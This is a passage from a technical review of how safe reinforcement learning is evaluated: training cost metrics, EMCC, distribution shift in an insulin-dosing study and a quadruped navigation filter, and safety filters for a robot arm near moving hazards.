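| C | 380 and 20 in turn, switching every 500 episodes | 10,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.200 | 1,800,000 |
| D | 380 for the first 5,000 episodes, then 20 | 100,000 | 3,800,000 | 0.038 | 1,800,000 |

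Testing only the finished policies would not distinguish these runs. The cost rate is ten times as high for B as for A, but it is the same for B and C, although B's cost stabilized halfway through training and C's never did. If C's training had stopped 500 episodes earlier, its final cost would have been 380. Ray and colleagues concede this weakness.

They also concede that a much longer run can average away a bad start, as in D. D includes all of B's accidents and then runs for 90,000 more episodes, yet its cost rate is less than a fifth of B's. The last column corrects for this by subtracting the cost of the final policy over the same number of episodes, which makes B and D equal. The correction requires running the final policy again, but only long enough to estimate its average cost.

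Ray and colleagues rank any agent that ends within the budget above any agent that ends over it, and they use the cost rate only to compare agents that both end within it. Run B would therefore rank above a robot that had a cost of 26 in every episode, even though that robot's total over 10,000 episodes is 260,000, about an eighth of B's. Vignola and colleagues' stricter condition from 2026 applies the budget to every training episode, and only Run A would meet it.

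The problem also shows up in real results. In GUARD, a three-jointed robot arm had to reach goals among eight static hazards. One of the algorithms, TRPO-SL, adds a safety layer that replaces each proposed action with the nearest one it predicts to be safe:

| Algorithm | Final cost per episode | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 23.86 | 0.0293 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.14 | 0.0057 |
| TRPO-SL | 0.48 | 0.0115 |

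The safety layer (TRPO-SL) has less than a quarter of the Lagrangian method's final cost but twice its cost rate, probably because of how it is trained. Zhao and colleagues run plain TRPO for the first third of training to collect the data that teaches the safety layer which actions are dangerous. If that third was about as dangerous as TRPO's average, it would contribute 0.0293 ÷ 3, or roughly 0.0098, to the safety layer's cost rate of 0.0115. Almost all the damage would then have happened before the safety layer was switched on. A developer should probably choose TRPO-SL for this arm if the first third of training can be done in a simulator, but not if training has to happen on the real arm from the beginning.

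### Short lapses and long ones

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, criticise cost rate for a different reason. It treats a single long violation like many brief ones. Their alternative is called expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC, and it starts from the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps in an episode. Take an episode of ten steps with these costs:

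0 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0

Five of the ten steps are unsafe, so the cost rate is 0.5. The longest unbroken series of unsafe steps has three steps, which gives 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3. If all five unsafe steps were consecutive, the cost rate would still be 0.5, but the second figure would rise to 0.5.

To get from single episodes to a whole training run, Eckel and colleagues take the highest value in each batch of episodes D and average over batches:

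$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{\text{longest series of unsafe steps in } \tau}{\text{length of } \tau}\right]$$

They calculate this separately for the first, middle and last third of training, because most exploration should happen early. In their experiments they also average only the highest tenth of the batch values, so the result describes the worst batches in each third.

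The two measures can disagree sharply. In a Safety-Gymnasium task where the Point robot earns reward for circling but must not cross certain boundaries, the averages over three seeds were:

| Algorithm | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third | Cost rate | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 74.73 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 182.4 |
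| CPO | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 13.23 |

SAC-Lagrangian, which also learns from a store of earlier experience, was unsafe in a third of its steps, about twice as often as TRPO-Lagrangian. But its violations were much shorter, which Eckel and colleagues consider an advantage. They argue that a long violation does more harm than a few occasional ones, and that brief crossings teach the robot where the boundary is.

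Whether that is right depends on what the cost represents. A motor that overheats for one long stretch may burn out, while the same number of hot seconds spread over a day may do no damage. But if each unsafe step is a blow to a person, spreading the blows out does not make them less harmful.

The comparison between these two algorithms is also uneven because, in this task, each TRPO-Lagrangian batch contains 20 episodes and each SAC-Lagrangian batch contains one. Taking the maximum of each batch and then the highest tenth of those maxima selects one episode in 200 for TRPO-Lagrangian and one in ten for SAC-Lagrangian, so the TRPO-Lagrangian figure would be higher even if both robots behaved identically. CPO also used batches of 20, so it can be compared fairly with TRPO-Lagrangian, and it did better on every measure in the table. This reverses the 2019 ranking and suggests that the order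 depends a good deal on the task and the tuning.

A low EMCC can also be misleading by itself. In another test by Eckel and colleagues, robots had to approach the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden zone around it. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC late in training because it took the shortest path through the zone. It had stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy. Eckel and colleagues point out that the cost curve reveals this, since it stays above the limit.

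### Noise or an immature policy

Neither measure records why a violation happened during learning. Algorithms like PPO usually train a robot's policy to output an average motor command, then add random noise to that command so that the robot tries new actions. The robot can therefore enter a hazard because the noise pushed it there or because its policy was steering it there anyway.

A tester can separate the two with saved snapshots of the policy. At several points in training, she stores a copy with its parameters frozen. She then runs each copy twice on the same set of layouts, once with the noise on and once with the noise off. Suppose the average costs per episode are as follows:

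| Snapshot | Noise on | Noise off | Due to noise | Due to immaturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 10% of training | 140 | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| After 50% of training | 60 | 35 | 25 | 15 |
| End of training | 26 | 20 | 6 | 0 |

The noise accounts for the difference between the first two columns. Immaturity accounts for the difference between a snapshot's noise-off cost and that of the final policy, which is 20 here. In symbols, with k for the snapshot:

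$$C_{\text{on}}(k) = \underbrace{C_{\text{on}}(k) - C_{\text{off}}(k)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{C_{\text{off}}(k) - C_{\text{off}}(\text{end})}_{\text{immaturity}} + C_{\text{off}}(\text{end})$$

Multiplying each row by the number of training episodes its snapshot represents gives an estimate for the whole run. In this example, immaturity is the bigger problem at first, and the best remedy would be a better starting policy, perhaps from a simulator or human demonstrations. By the halfway point the noise matters more, so the developer could reduce it, at least near hazards.

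The split has limits. Noise sometimes helps, for instance by freeing a robot stuck inside a hazard, and its share is then negative. The policy also learns from the experience that noise produces. Reducing the noise would immediately lower the figure in the noise column but might slow the policy's learning, and we would need a second training run to find out.

Ray and colleagues, Eckel and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues report their training costs without separating the effects of noise from those of an immature policy. *Benchmarking Safety Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) partly addresses this by proposing separate measures for training and testing, on the grounds that each reveals details the other misses. But comparing the two phases means comparing thousands of immature policies with noise to one finished policy, so the effects of noise and immaturity remain mixed.

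### Gremlins, ghosts and familiar layouts

Safety Gym's moving obstacles, called gremlins, appear only in the button task, which accounts for 6 of the 18 environments. A robot may hit a gremlin during training because it is still learning, or because gremlins are so fast and hard to predict that even a fully trained robot would hit one. The cost rate counts both kinds of collision together. Comparing the button task with the goal task doesn't separate them, because the tasks themselves also differ.

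The simulator returns a separate cost for each kind of element, although Ray and colleagues merge them in their experiments. Logging gremlin contacts separately, both during training and for the final policy with learning off, would help isolate the harm from moving obstacles. The log would still miss some of this harm, because the simulator records a hazard cost when a robot swerves away from a gremlin into a hazard.

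GUARD comes closer to a proper comparison. It offers the same robots and goal task with either eight static hazards or eight ghosts, which are danger zones that move slowly towards the robot. Both versions calculate cost in the same way. A separate policy trains on each version, so the ghosts are not a distribution shift. GUARD's tables show that TRPO's cost rises for eight of the nine robots when ghosts replace hazards, though two of the rises are tiny (from 9.81 to 9.88 for a two-legged walker and from 1.68 to 1.73 for a drone). The cost falls for the Point robot, from 7.46 to 6.83, although Zhao and colleagues write that it rises for every robot. These are averages over only two seeds, so small differences may be due to chance.

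Changes in return also make the large cost increases hard to interpret. The three-jointed arm's cost rose from 23.9 to 35.7, while its return rose from about 20 to 95. A policy with nearly five times the return is evidently behaving quite differently, and some of the extra cost may come from that behaviour rather than from dodging ghosts badly.

None of these experiments tests distribution shift. Ray and colleagues randomized the layouts partly because they were concerned about it, but the final policy faces layouts from the same distribution as in training. A good score therefore can't show how the policy would behave if the hazards were twice as large, or if one stood in a corner where the simulator had never put one.

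Ray and colleagues didn't divide their layouts into training and test sets, but they note that their software makes this easy, and they suggest training a robot at level 1 and then moving it to level 2. They want to know how quickly it adapts to the new safety requirements, so it would keep learning after the move, and the violation count would again include exploration risk. Freezing the policy before the move would prevent this. In the goal task, however, the definition of a violation also changes. Level 1 has a vase that the robot may hit without penalty, while level 2 counts every contact with a vase as a violation. A robot that behaved exactly as before would record more violations, so the tester would need to count vase contacts at both levels to measure the effect of the denser layout.

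## Distribution shift alone: unseen patients and unseen maps

Two studies from 2026 freeze a trained policy and test it in new conditions. One trains a policy to recommend insulin doses for a single simulated patient and tests it on nine others. The other trains a four-legged robot on five maps and tests it on new maps with only stationary obstacles.

Both studies also put a safety filter between the policy and the environment. If a filtered policy stays safe after a shift, a single test score doesn't show whether what it learned still applies or the filter corrected its mistakes.

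### What the dosing policy observes

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, simulate the blood glucose of people with diabetes. The aim is to keep it between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Insulin lowers glucose and carbohydrates raise it. Low glucose (hypoglycaemia) is a more acute danger than high glucose.

Every five minutes, the policy receives 14 numbers, including the glucose sensor reading and its trend, the injected insulin that is still active, the carbohydrates still in the gut, the time of day, and the time and size of the next scheduled meal. The policy then recommends a dose of insulin and an amount of carbohydrates, either of which can be zero. It does not control the steady background insulin that some patients get from a pump.

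The simulator rejects recommendations for insulin when the sensor reads below 70 and for meals when it reads above 200. It also requires an hour between doses and allows at most eight doses and seven meals a day. These limits apply in training and in every test, so even a policy without a shield has some protection.

The policy never observes how strongly insulin acts on the patient, how quickly the gut absorbs a meal or how quickly the body clears insulin. Suppose two patients both have a glucose reading of 160, and the policy recommends two units of insulin for each. If one unit lowers glucose by 30 in the first patient and by 50 in the second, the first ends up at a safe 100 and the second at a dangerous 60, even though the policy may have received the same 14 numbers for both. This difference between patients is a change in the transition rule, like the polished floor in the second warehouse.

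*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives a common explanation, that policies fail in new scenarios because the states in deployment differ from those in training. A policy can also fail on a new patient in a state that looks completely familiar.

### One patient in training, nine in the test

The simulator models ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Kwon and colleagues combine each age group with three settings: type 1 diabetes with a pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. They train eight safe algorithms on each of the nine combinations, for a total of 72 experiments. Three of the algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, were also used in Safety Gym. The other five also learn under a cost constraint.

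Each policy trains only on patient 1 of its group, for 5 million steps, or about 48 simulated years at 288 steps a day. The frozen policy then treats patients 2 to 10 for seven simulated days each. Training episodes last only one day, but the results for the training patient also come from seven-day runs, so the longer test can't explain the difference between patients.

The main measure is time in range, the percentage of time that glucose spends between 70 and 180. A second measure, the risk index, is the average of this quantity over all glucose values G:

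$$r = 10\,f(G)^2, \qquad f(G) = 1.509\,\big((\ln G)^{1.084} - 5.381\big)$$

It is close to zero at 112 and rises faster on the low side than on the high side. A value of 54, which is 16 below the range, scores about 18, and so does a value of 230, which is 50 above it. Without a shield, the results were:

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient (%) | Time in range, new patients (%) | Change | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
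|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 88.08 | 75.42 | −12.66 | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CUP | 89.36 | 77.70 | −11.66 | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| CPO | 87.28 | 76.73 | −10.55 | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| CRPO | 84.94 | 74.50 | −10.45 | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.29 | 75.20 | −10.09 | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| RCPO | 82.98 | 74.09 | −8.89 | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.79 | 74.43 | −8.37 | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.74 | 38.75 | +2.01 | 20.34 | 19.97 |

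PCPO never learned to control even its training patient, so its small improvement means little. The other seven lost between 8.4 and 12.7 percentage points of time in range, and a ten-point loss means 2.4 more hours a day outside the range. All seven had more than 80 per cent time in range and a risk index under 5 on the training patient, but none achieved either on the new patients. Kwon and colleagues call this loss the safety generalization gap.

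This comparison changes only the patient, so it isolates a distribution shift. But patients differ in many ways at once, including insulin sensitivity, absorption, body weight and the maximum dose, which the simulator uses to convert the policy's output into units of insulin. The comparison therefore cannot show whether a single bodily trait causes the gap.

Some patients may also be harder to treat than patient 1, whatever the policy trained on. Suppose a policy trained on patient 1 reaches 88 per cent on that patient and 76 per cent on patient 5, while a policy trained on patient 5 reaches 80 per cent on patient 5. Then 8 of the 12 lost points come from the difficulty of patient 5, and 4 come from not having trained on that patient. Kwon and colleagues can't separate these two causes because they never train on the other patients.

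They argue that training on one patient forces the policy to learn general dynamics instead of memorising many bodies. I expect the opposite because, as in lava world, training on a single case doesn't reward an agent for learning anything that works elsewhere. The policy is also a small network that uses only the current 14 numbers, so it has no record of how the patient responded to earlier doses. Real patient data may be scarce, as Kwon and colleagues point out, but simulated patients aren't. Training on five patients and testing on the other five would show how much of the gap disappears with more varied training.

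### The shield, step by step

Jin and colleagues gave their Dyna-Q shield a correct list of safe actions for the test layout. No such list exists for a new patient, so the shield of Kwon and colleagues has to forecast what each action would do. It works as follows:

1. If glucose is below 60, the rescue rule pushes the policy towards 15 grams of carbohydrates and away from any insulin. It uses only the current reading, so a bad forecast can't affect it.
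2. From 60 up to 80, the forecast is off. In this zone, small forecasting errors made the shield overreact with repeated, unnecessary carbohydrates.
3. At 80 or above, the shield takes the policy's most probable insulin doses, pairs each with every possible meal size, and forecasts the glucose curve for each pair.
4. It penalises a pair if the lowest point of the curve is under 80, or if the highest point is above a limit somewhat below 180.
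5. Between 70 and 180, another fixed rule penalises all but the two lowest dose levels.

The forecast matters because insulin acts slowly. A second dose can look reasonable while the first is still working, and the two together can push glucose too low an hour later. A rule that uses only the current reading detects this too late.

A penalty makes an action less likely but doesn't forbid it. The software subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the action's score before converting scores into probabilities, and subtracting 5 divides the action's odds by about 148. If the policy gave a risky dose a probability of 90 per cent and a safe one 10 per cent, the risky dose would still have a probability of 5.7 per cent after the smallest penalty.

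The forecasts come from a neural network that has learned several typical patterns of glucose change. For each patient, it finds the mixture of patterns that best fits a sample of that patient's data:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w \|Gw - y\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

Here G holds the patterns the network produces, y the glucose changes that occurred, and w the mixture weights, while λ discourages extreme weights. The policy stays frozen but the shield adapts to the new patient, so part of any gain may come from the shield's extra information about that patient.

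The threshold of 80 includes a safety margin of 10 above the clinical limit of 70. If the forecast is never more than 10 too high, an action with a forecast minimum of at least 80 can't take the patient's glucose below 70. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the forecast error stays within this margin with probability at least 1 − α, an action that the shield permits keeps glucose at 70 or above over the forecast period with at least the same probability.

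They justify the margin of 10 by noting that it is around twice the forecasting error, which they put at 4.42 mg/dL. But an appendix reports much larger errors on unseen test data. The average absolute error is 30.0 for children with type 1 diabetes, 16.3 for adolescents and 12.8 for adults. For the two groups of children with type 2, it is 20.0 and 19.1. If these figures are in mg/dL, as the paper's definitions imply, the average error exceeds the margin in these five of the nine groups. The averages include forecasts that were too low, which can't cause hypoglycaemia, so they don't prove that the theorem's condition fails. But the margin looks small for a child with type 1 diabetes.

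### Forecast or fixed rules?

The shield improved time in range on the new patients in almost every case. The table gives the change in percentage points:

| Algorithm | Type 1, pump | Type 2, pump | Type 2, no pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.05 | +14.15 | +4.46 |
| CPO | +4.70 | +13.54 | +5.17 |
| RCPO | +6.90 | +12.73 | +0.93 |
| CRPO | +7.83 | +7.96 | +11.80 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.79 | +4.13 | +0.67 |
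| FOCOPS | +3.07 | +3.48 | +5.44 |
| CUP | −0.22 | +4.22 | +3.66 |
| PCPO | −0.14 | +2.00 | +2.92 |

The gains of 13 to 14 per cent reported in the abstract for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO are the two largest in the table. The averages over the three settings are 8.9 points for PPO-Lagrangian and 7.8 for CPO. CRPO's gain of 11.80 also needs caution because its shielded result has a spread of 0.00 over what should be three training runs, which is hardly possible unless the figure comes from a single run.

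Kwon and colleagues compare their predictive shield with one that uses fixed rules and no forecast. For CPO on type 1 patients, the rule-based shield reduced the rate of low-glucose events from 12.43 to 1.83 per cent but raised the rate of high-glucose events from 0.34 to 7.11 per cent. The predictive shield reduced the two rates to 5.52 and 0.17 per cent and produced more time in range. It was better overall, but anyone who cares mainly about hypoglycaemia might prefer the rule-based shield, which had fewer low-glucose events with all eight algorithms in type 1 patients.

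This comparison doesn't isolate the forecast's effect, because the two shields also have different fixed rules. The rule-based shield gives rescue carbohydrates when glucose is below 70, whereas the predictive shield doesn't give them until glucose reaches 60. The rule-based shield also blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, and it forces a correction dose above 250 if little insulin is active. Kwon and colleagues observed that such corrections can overshoot, which triggers rescue carbohydrates and sends glucose up again. The predictive shield doesn't force correction doses, so it might have done better even without a forecast.

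No experiment removes the forecast or the fixed rules from the predictive shield to measure their separate effects. The rescue rule's block on insulin can't explain the gains, because the simulator already rejects all insulin when glucose is below 70. The rule's forced carbohydrates could explain them. In type 2 patients without a pump, glucose fluctuated more with the shield than without it for three algorithms, and Kwon and colleagues attribute such increases to corrective meals.

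The limit on doses when glucose is between 70 and 180 may matter even more, because glucose is in that range most of the time. But according to the paper, the shield changes nothing when the forecast flags no action, so it is unclear whether this limit always applies. Running the same frozen policies with the fixed rules alone, the forecast alone and both together would settle the question.

### Why a filter should check that the robot can stop

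A new map is a more visible change than a new patient. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) trained a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about 70 centimetres long, to walk to a goal without hitting anything. The policy sets the forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate ten times a second, and a separate frozen controller moves the legs. A laser scanner measures the distance to obstacles up to 5 metres away in 120 directions.

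The filter builds on control barrier functions. A barrier function h is a number that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger, such as the distance to a wall minus the required clearance. The filter permits only commands for which

$$\dot{h} + \alpha h \ge 0$$

where h with a dot is the rate of change of h, and α sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. With α = 1 per second, a robot with a margin of 2 metres may approach the wall at 2 metres per second, and one with a margin of 10 centimetres may approach at 10 centimetres per second. If the policy's command meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest command that does.

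This works if the robot can change its speed at will, but real brakes have limits. Suppose the robot with the 2-metre margin can slow by only 0.5 metres per second each second. It needs 2² ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, so it will hit the wall even though the condition allowed that speed.

Cinun and Hu therefore add a second test. At every update, the filter simulates what would happen if the robot began stopping immediately. It checks 20 moments over the next four seconds against all 120 laser readings. The robot must avoid every obstacle and end up somewhere it can safely remain. If a proposed command would make a safe stop impossible, the filter changes the command while there is still room to stop. This is called a backup control barrier function.

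Solving for thousands of conditions at once is slow, so the filter merges them into one number with a smooth version of the minimum:

$$\operatorname{softmin}(c_1,\dots,c_M) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-\kappa c_i}$$

Each c is the margin of one condition, M is the number of conditions, and κ controls how closely the result follows the true minimum. The result is never higher than the smallest margin, so if it is positive, every condition holds. With SAFTER's settings it can be up to about 0.16 below that margin, which makes the filter slightly more cautious than necessary. The whole calculation takes 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 30.5 when a solver handles every condition separately.

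The stopping test also requires a larger safety distance. Normally, obstacles must stay outside an ellipse that extends 0.59 metres ahead of the robot's centre and 0.39 metres to each side. After the simulated stop, the ellipse grows by 0.60 metres in every direction. In the filter's model, the robot needs only 25 centimetres to stop from its top speed of 2 metres per second. Some of SAFTER's advantage over filters without a stopping test may therefore come from keeping a greater distance. Cinun and Hu observe wider detours, but they don't report testing an ordinary barrier filter with the larger ellipse.

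### Three graded maps and two real ones

The five training maps measure 15 by 15 metres and contain cylinders with a radius of 0.6 metres. Cinun and Hu then test the frozen policy on three new simulated maps:

| Map | What is new |
|---|---|
| Low-Shift | More obstacles, with the start and goal areas swapped |
| Medium-Shift | Narrower passages between the rows of obstacles |
| High-Shift | Obstacles of different sizes, a square obstacle, and even narrower gaps |

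The obstacles never move, so these are changes in the rule for starting an episode, and the robot can detect them with its scanner. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the goal. All the methods in it use the learning algorithm Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), and each filter stays on during the test:

| Method | Low-Shift | Medium-Shift | High-Shift | Real map 1 | Real map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
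| SAC without a filter | 34.2 | 20.8 | 17.4 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| SAC with an ordinary barrier filter | 69.0 | 48.4 | 33.8 | 56.7 | 16.7 |
| Same stopping test as SAFTER, with a numerical solver | 99.4 | 75.0 | 67.4 | not tested | not tested |
| SAFTER | 98.8 | 88.6 | 61.4 | 73.3 | 76.7 |

SAFTER succeeded in 99.7 per cent of runs on the training maps, 38 percentage points more than on the hardest new map. Every failed run on the new maps ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the boundary wall, and none timed out, so the drop in success was entirely due to safety failures.

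Cinun and Hu prove that their filter keeps the robot safe in a simplified model with continuous control and fixed laser readings. The real filter updates ten times a second, and the proof doesn't cover errors in following the commands, obstacles hidden from the scanner or moving obstacles. The filter's frequent failures therefore contradict the proof less than they seem to.

High-Shift changes the size, shape and spacing of the obstacles together, so we can't tell from its score which change the robot struggled with. Finding out would require a separate map for each change. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) describes a simpler test, which adds agents and obstacles on a map of fixed size. Even in that test, more obstacles in the same area leave narrower gaps, so number and spacing change together.

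The real maps combine a new layout with a real robot, real sensors and a real floor. Rebuilding one of the training maps in the laboratory would have helped separate the effect of the layout from that of the hardware. Each map also had only 30 trials. On the first real map, SAFTER succeeded 22 times and the best competitor, CBF-RL, 19 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the second, SAFTER succeeded 23 times and no other method succeeded more than five times.

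### With the filter off

Cinun and Hu also ran their trained policies on the training maps with the filter switched off. SEA-Nav and CBF-RL are two other recent methods for robot navigation, and the figures are percentages of runs:

| Method | Success, filter off | Success, filter on | Failure, filter off | Failure, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Nav | 89.7 | 91.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| CBF-RL | 84.3 | 84.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
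| Ordinary barrier filter | 76.6 | 90.1 | 20.7 | 8.0 |
| SAFTER | 95.1 | 99.7 | 4.9 | 0.3 |

The filter-off columns estimate what the policy learned, and the difference between off and on estimates what the filter corrects. SEA-Nav and the ordinary barrier filter performed almost equally well with their filters on. SEA-Nav's policy was nearly as safe without its filter, whereas the other policy relied heavily on its filter. SAFTER's policy was the safest without a filter, and adding its filter prevented most of the remaining failures.

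Switching the filter off is itself a small distribution shift for a policy that trained with it, because the robot now carries out commands that the filter would have altered. SAFTER's policy also takes its previous proposed command and its previous executed command as inputs. In training, these differed whenever the filter changed a command, but without the filter they are nearly always the same. A low filter-off score could therefore be partly due to this shift.

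To find out how a filter copes with a shift, an experimenter needs four tests of the same frozen policy. Each of the two studies reports three of them:

| | Training conditions, filter off | Training conditions, filter on | New conditions, filter off | New conditions, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Cinun and Hu | yes | yes | no | yes |

Kwon and colleagues can show that their shield helps new patients, but not that it repairs damage from the distribution shift, because it might raise time in range by just as much for the training patient. In that case it would be a better way of dosing insulin, and the gap between the training patient and new patients would remain.

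Cinun and Hu report no test of SAFTER's trained policy on the new maps without the filter. SAFTER's 61.4 per cent on High-Shift could therefore come from a policy that performs fairly well by itself or from a poor policy that the filter repeatedly corrects. SAC's 17.4 per cent without a filter doesn't settle this, because that policy also trained without one.

### Learning through the filter

One further experiment changes how the policy learns while leaving the filter as it is. SAC has a second network, the critic, which estimates the future reward of each executed command. To improve the policy, the algorithm calculates how a small change in the proposed command would change the critic's estimate Q. Because the filter sits between the proposed and the executed command, the calculation has two factors:

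$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial u_{\text{proposed}}} = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial u_{\text{executed}}} \cdot \frac{\partial u_{\text{executed}}}{\partial u_{\text{proposed}}}$$

Suppose there is a wall ahead, and the filter limits the forward speed to 0.5 metres per second. The robot walks at 0.5 whether the policy proposes 1.5 or 1.6. The second factor is therefore zero for forward speed but one for sideways speed, which the filter doesn't restrict here. With the exact gradient, learning affects only the sideways speed, and the policy can learn to steer the robot around the wall.

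A common shortcut replaces the filter's part of the second factor with the identity, as if the filter passed every command on unchanged. If the critic then assigns higher value to more forward speed, the algorithm keeps raising the proposed speed, even though the robot's motion doesn't change. The policy may learn to propose commands that the filter overrides instead of learning a way round.

Cinun and Hu compared the two versions with the same filter, which stayed on in the tests. They also tried each version with and without a small penalty for commands that the filter had to correct. The success rates were:

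| Gradient through the filter | Penalty for corrections | Low-Shift | Medium-Shift | High-Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | yes | 98.8 | 88.6 | 61.4 |
| Identity | yes | 89.8 | 41.6 | 6.2 |
| Exact | no | 95.6 | 94.4 | 76.2 |
| Identity | no | 76.8 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

On the hardest map, success fell from 61.4 to 6.2 per cent with the identity gradient. The same filter was on in both cases, so the difference must come from what the policies learned. The low success rate is also good evidence that a filter can't make up for a bad policy.

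The results are weaker evidence that the exact gradient protects specifically against shift, because Cinun and Hu give no success rates for the identity version on the training maps, where it may already have been worse. The reported spreads also probably show little about how much a new training run would change the result. Each success rate is an average over 25 batches of 20 runs (500 runs per map). For a single policy with a true success rate of 61.4 per cent, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points between batches, close to the reported 10.2. Still, the identity gradient did worse in all six comparisons, so its disadvantage is unlikely to be due to chance, though its exact size is uncertain.

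The standard version of SAFTER penalises corrections to discourage the policy from relying on its filter. With the exact gradient, removing this penalty reduced the failure rate on all three maps, from 1.2 to 0.2 per cent on Low-Shift, from 11.4 to 1.8 per cent on Medium-Shift and from 38.6 to 20.6 per cent on High-Shift. The success rate on Low-Shift fell slightly, but only because 4.2 per cent of the runs timed out without a collision.

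## Moving obstacles: the same scenes with the hazard still and moving

The obstacles on Cinun and Hu's maps never moved, so a laser reading stayed accurate for as long as the filter used it. If an obstacle moves, the robot's information about it goes out of date. MiniGrid's room with moving obstacles has no version where they stay still, so it can't show how many collisions this causes. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) test one frozen policy in the same scenes with the obstacle still and moving, with and without safety filters.

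### A robot arm and a scripted hazard

Agarwal and Raghunathan use a public version of π0.5 for LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks with everyday objects. π0.5 is a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", and outputs robot arm movements. It learned from recorded demonstrations and does not learn during the test, so exploration risk does not affect the results.

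LIBERO's objects rarely get in the arm's way, so in *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) created SafeLIBERO by adding a hazard, an object that the arm must not disturb, to 16 LIBERO tasks. Each task has one version with the hazard near the object to be picked up and one with the hazard across the arm's path. Each method runs 50 episodes in each of the 32 resulting scenes, for a total of 1,600 static episodes.

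Agarwal and Raghunathan then reuse SafeLIBERO's scenes with the hazard on a commanded path, under six conditions:

- In the stationary condition, the hazard stays where it is.
- In the three escape conditions, it moves 50, 150 or 300 mm in one direction and stops.
- In the shuttle condition, it travels back and forth over 300 mm.
- In the orbit condition, it circles with a radius of 25 mm.

The speed is always 50 mm per second. Each condition has 13 scenes with 48 starting states each, or 624 episodes per method. All methods run the same episodes with the same random seed.

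All three filters in the comparison use control barrier functions. AEGIS, from Hu and colleagues, encloses the hazard in an ellipsoid at the start of the episode and never updates the ellipsoid. It protects only the gripper end of the arm. OSCBF filters motor torques and represents the arm as a set of spheres. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter, the multi-link shield, covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids. It tracks the hazard four times a second by following its pixels from one camera image to the next.

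The cells below give the percentages of episodes with a collision, with the task completed (success), and with the task completed without a collision (safe success):

| Condition | No filter | AEGIS | OSCBF | Multi-link shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, 32 scenes | 83.44 / 60.00 / 15.06 | 30.75 / 64.88 / 49.75 | 66.88 / 60.56 / 27.88 | 27.00 / 60.31 / 51.69 |
| Stationary, 13 scenes | 83.49 / 53.53 / 14.74 | 22.76 / 62.98 / 51.60 | 57.85 / 60.42 / 34.62 | 21.15 / 60.26 / 52.40 |
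| Escape 50 mm | 72.76 / 56.41 / 23.88 | 42.47 / 58.17 / 39.42 | 57.69 / 58.65 / 33.49 | 25.32 / 55.29 / 44.07 |
| Escape 150 mm | 53.04 / 65.38 / 39.58 | 40.22 / 53.69 / 37.50 | 41.83 / 64.90 / 45.67 | 24.52 / 58.49 / 49.04 |
| Escape 300 mm | 45.99 / 67.63 / 42.15 | 29.17 / 62.66 / 46.63 | 31.73 / 69.87 / 53.53 | 22.44 / 64.58 / 56.41 |
| Shuttle 300 mm | 59.62 / 68.59 / 37.18 | 41.67 / 63.14 / 43.91 | 44.71 / 68.75 / 47.92 | 36.54 / 62.82 / 51.92 |
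| Orbit 25 mm | 78.85 / 66.03 / 18.59 | 38.14 / 74.68 / 50.32 | 59.94 / 68.43 / 36.06 | 33.65 / 66.83 / 48.72 |

### Fewer collisions with a moving hazard

Without a filter, the arm's collision rate is highest when the hazard stands still. As the hazard moves further away, collisions fall and the success rate rises. This is probably because SafeLIBERO places the hazard where the arm is about to go, so the arm's path is clearer when the hazard moves away.

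The filters have to be judged against this background. The next table compares the stationary condition with the average of the three escapes and the shuttle, which use the same 13 scenes:

| Method | Collisions, stationary (%) | Collisions, moving (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 83.49 | 57.85 | −25.64 |
| OSCBF | 57.85 | 43.99 | −13.86 |
| Multi-link shield | 21.15 | 27.21 | +6.06 |
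| AEGIS | 22.76 | 38.38 | +15.62 |

Motion made the scenes easier for an unprotected arm, but AEGIS had many more collisions. It keeps guarding the place where the hazard used to be. Its worst result is the 50 mm escape, probably because the hazard has left the guarded ellipsoid but is still in the arm's way. After a 300 mm escape, the ellipsoid is just as wrong, but the arm is less likely to meet the hazard.

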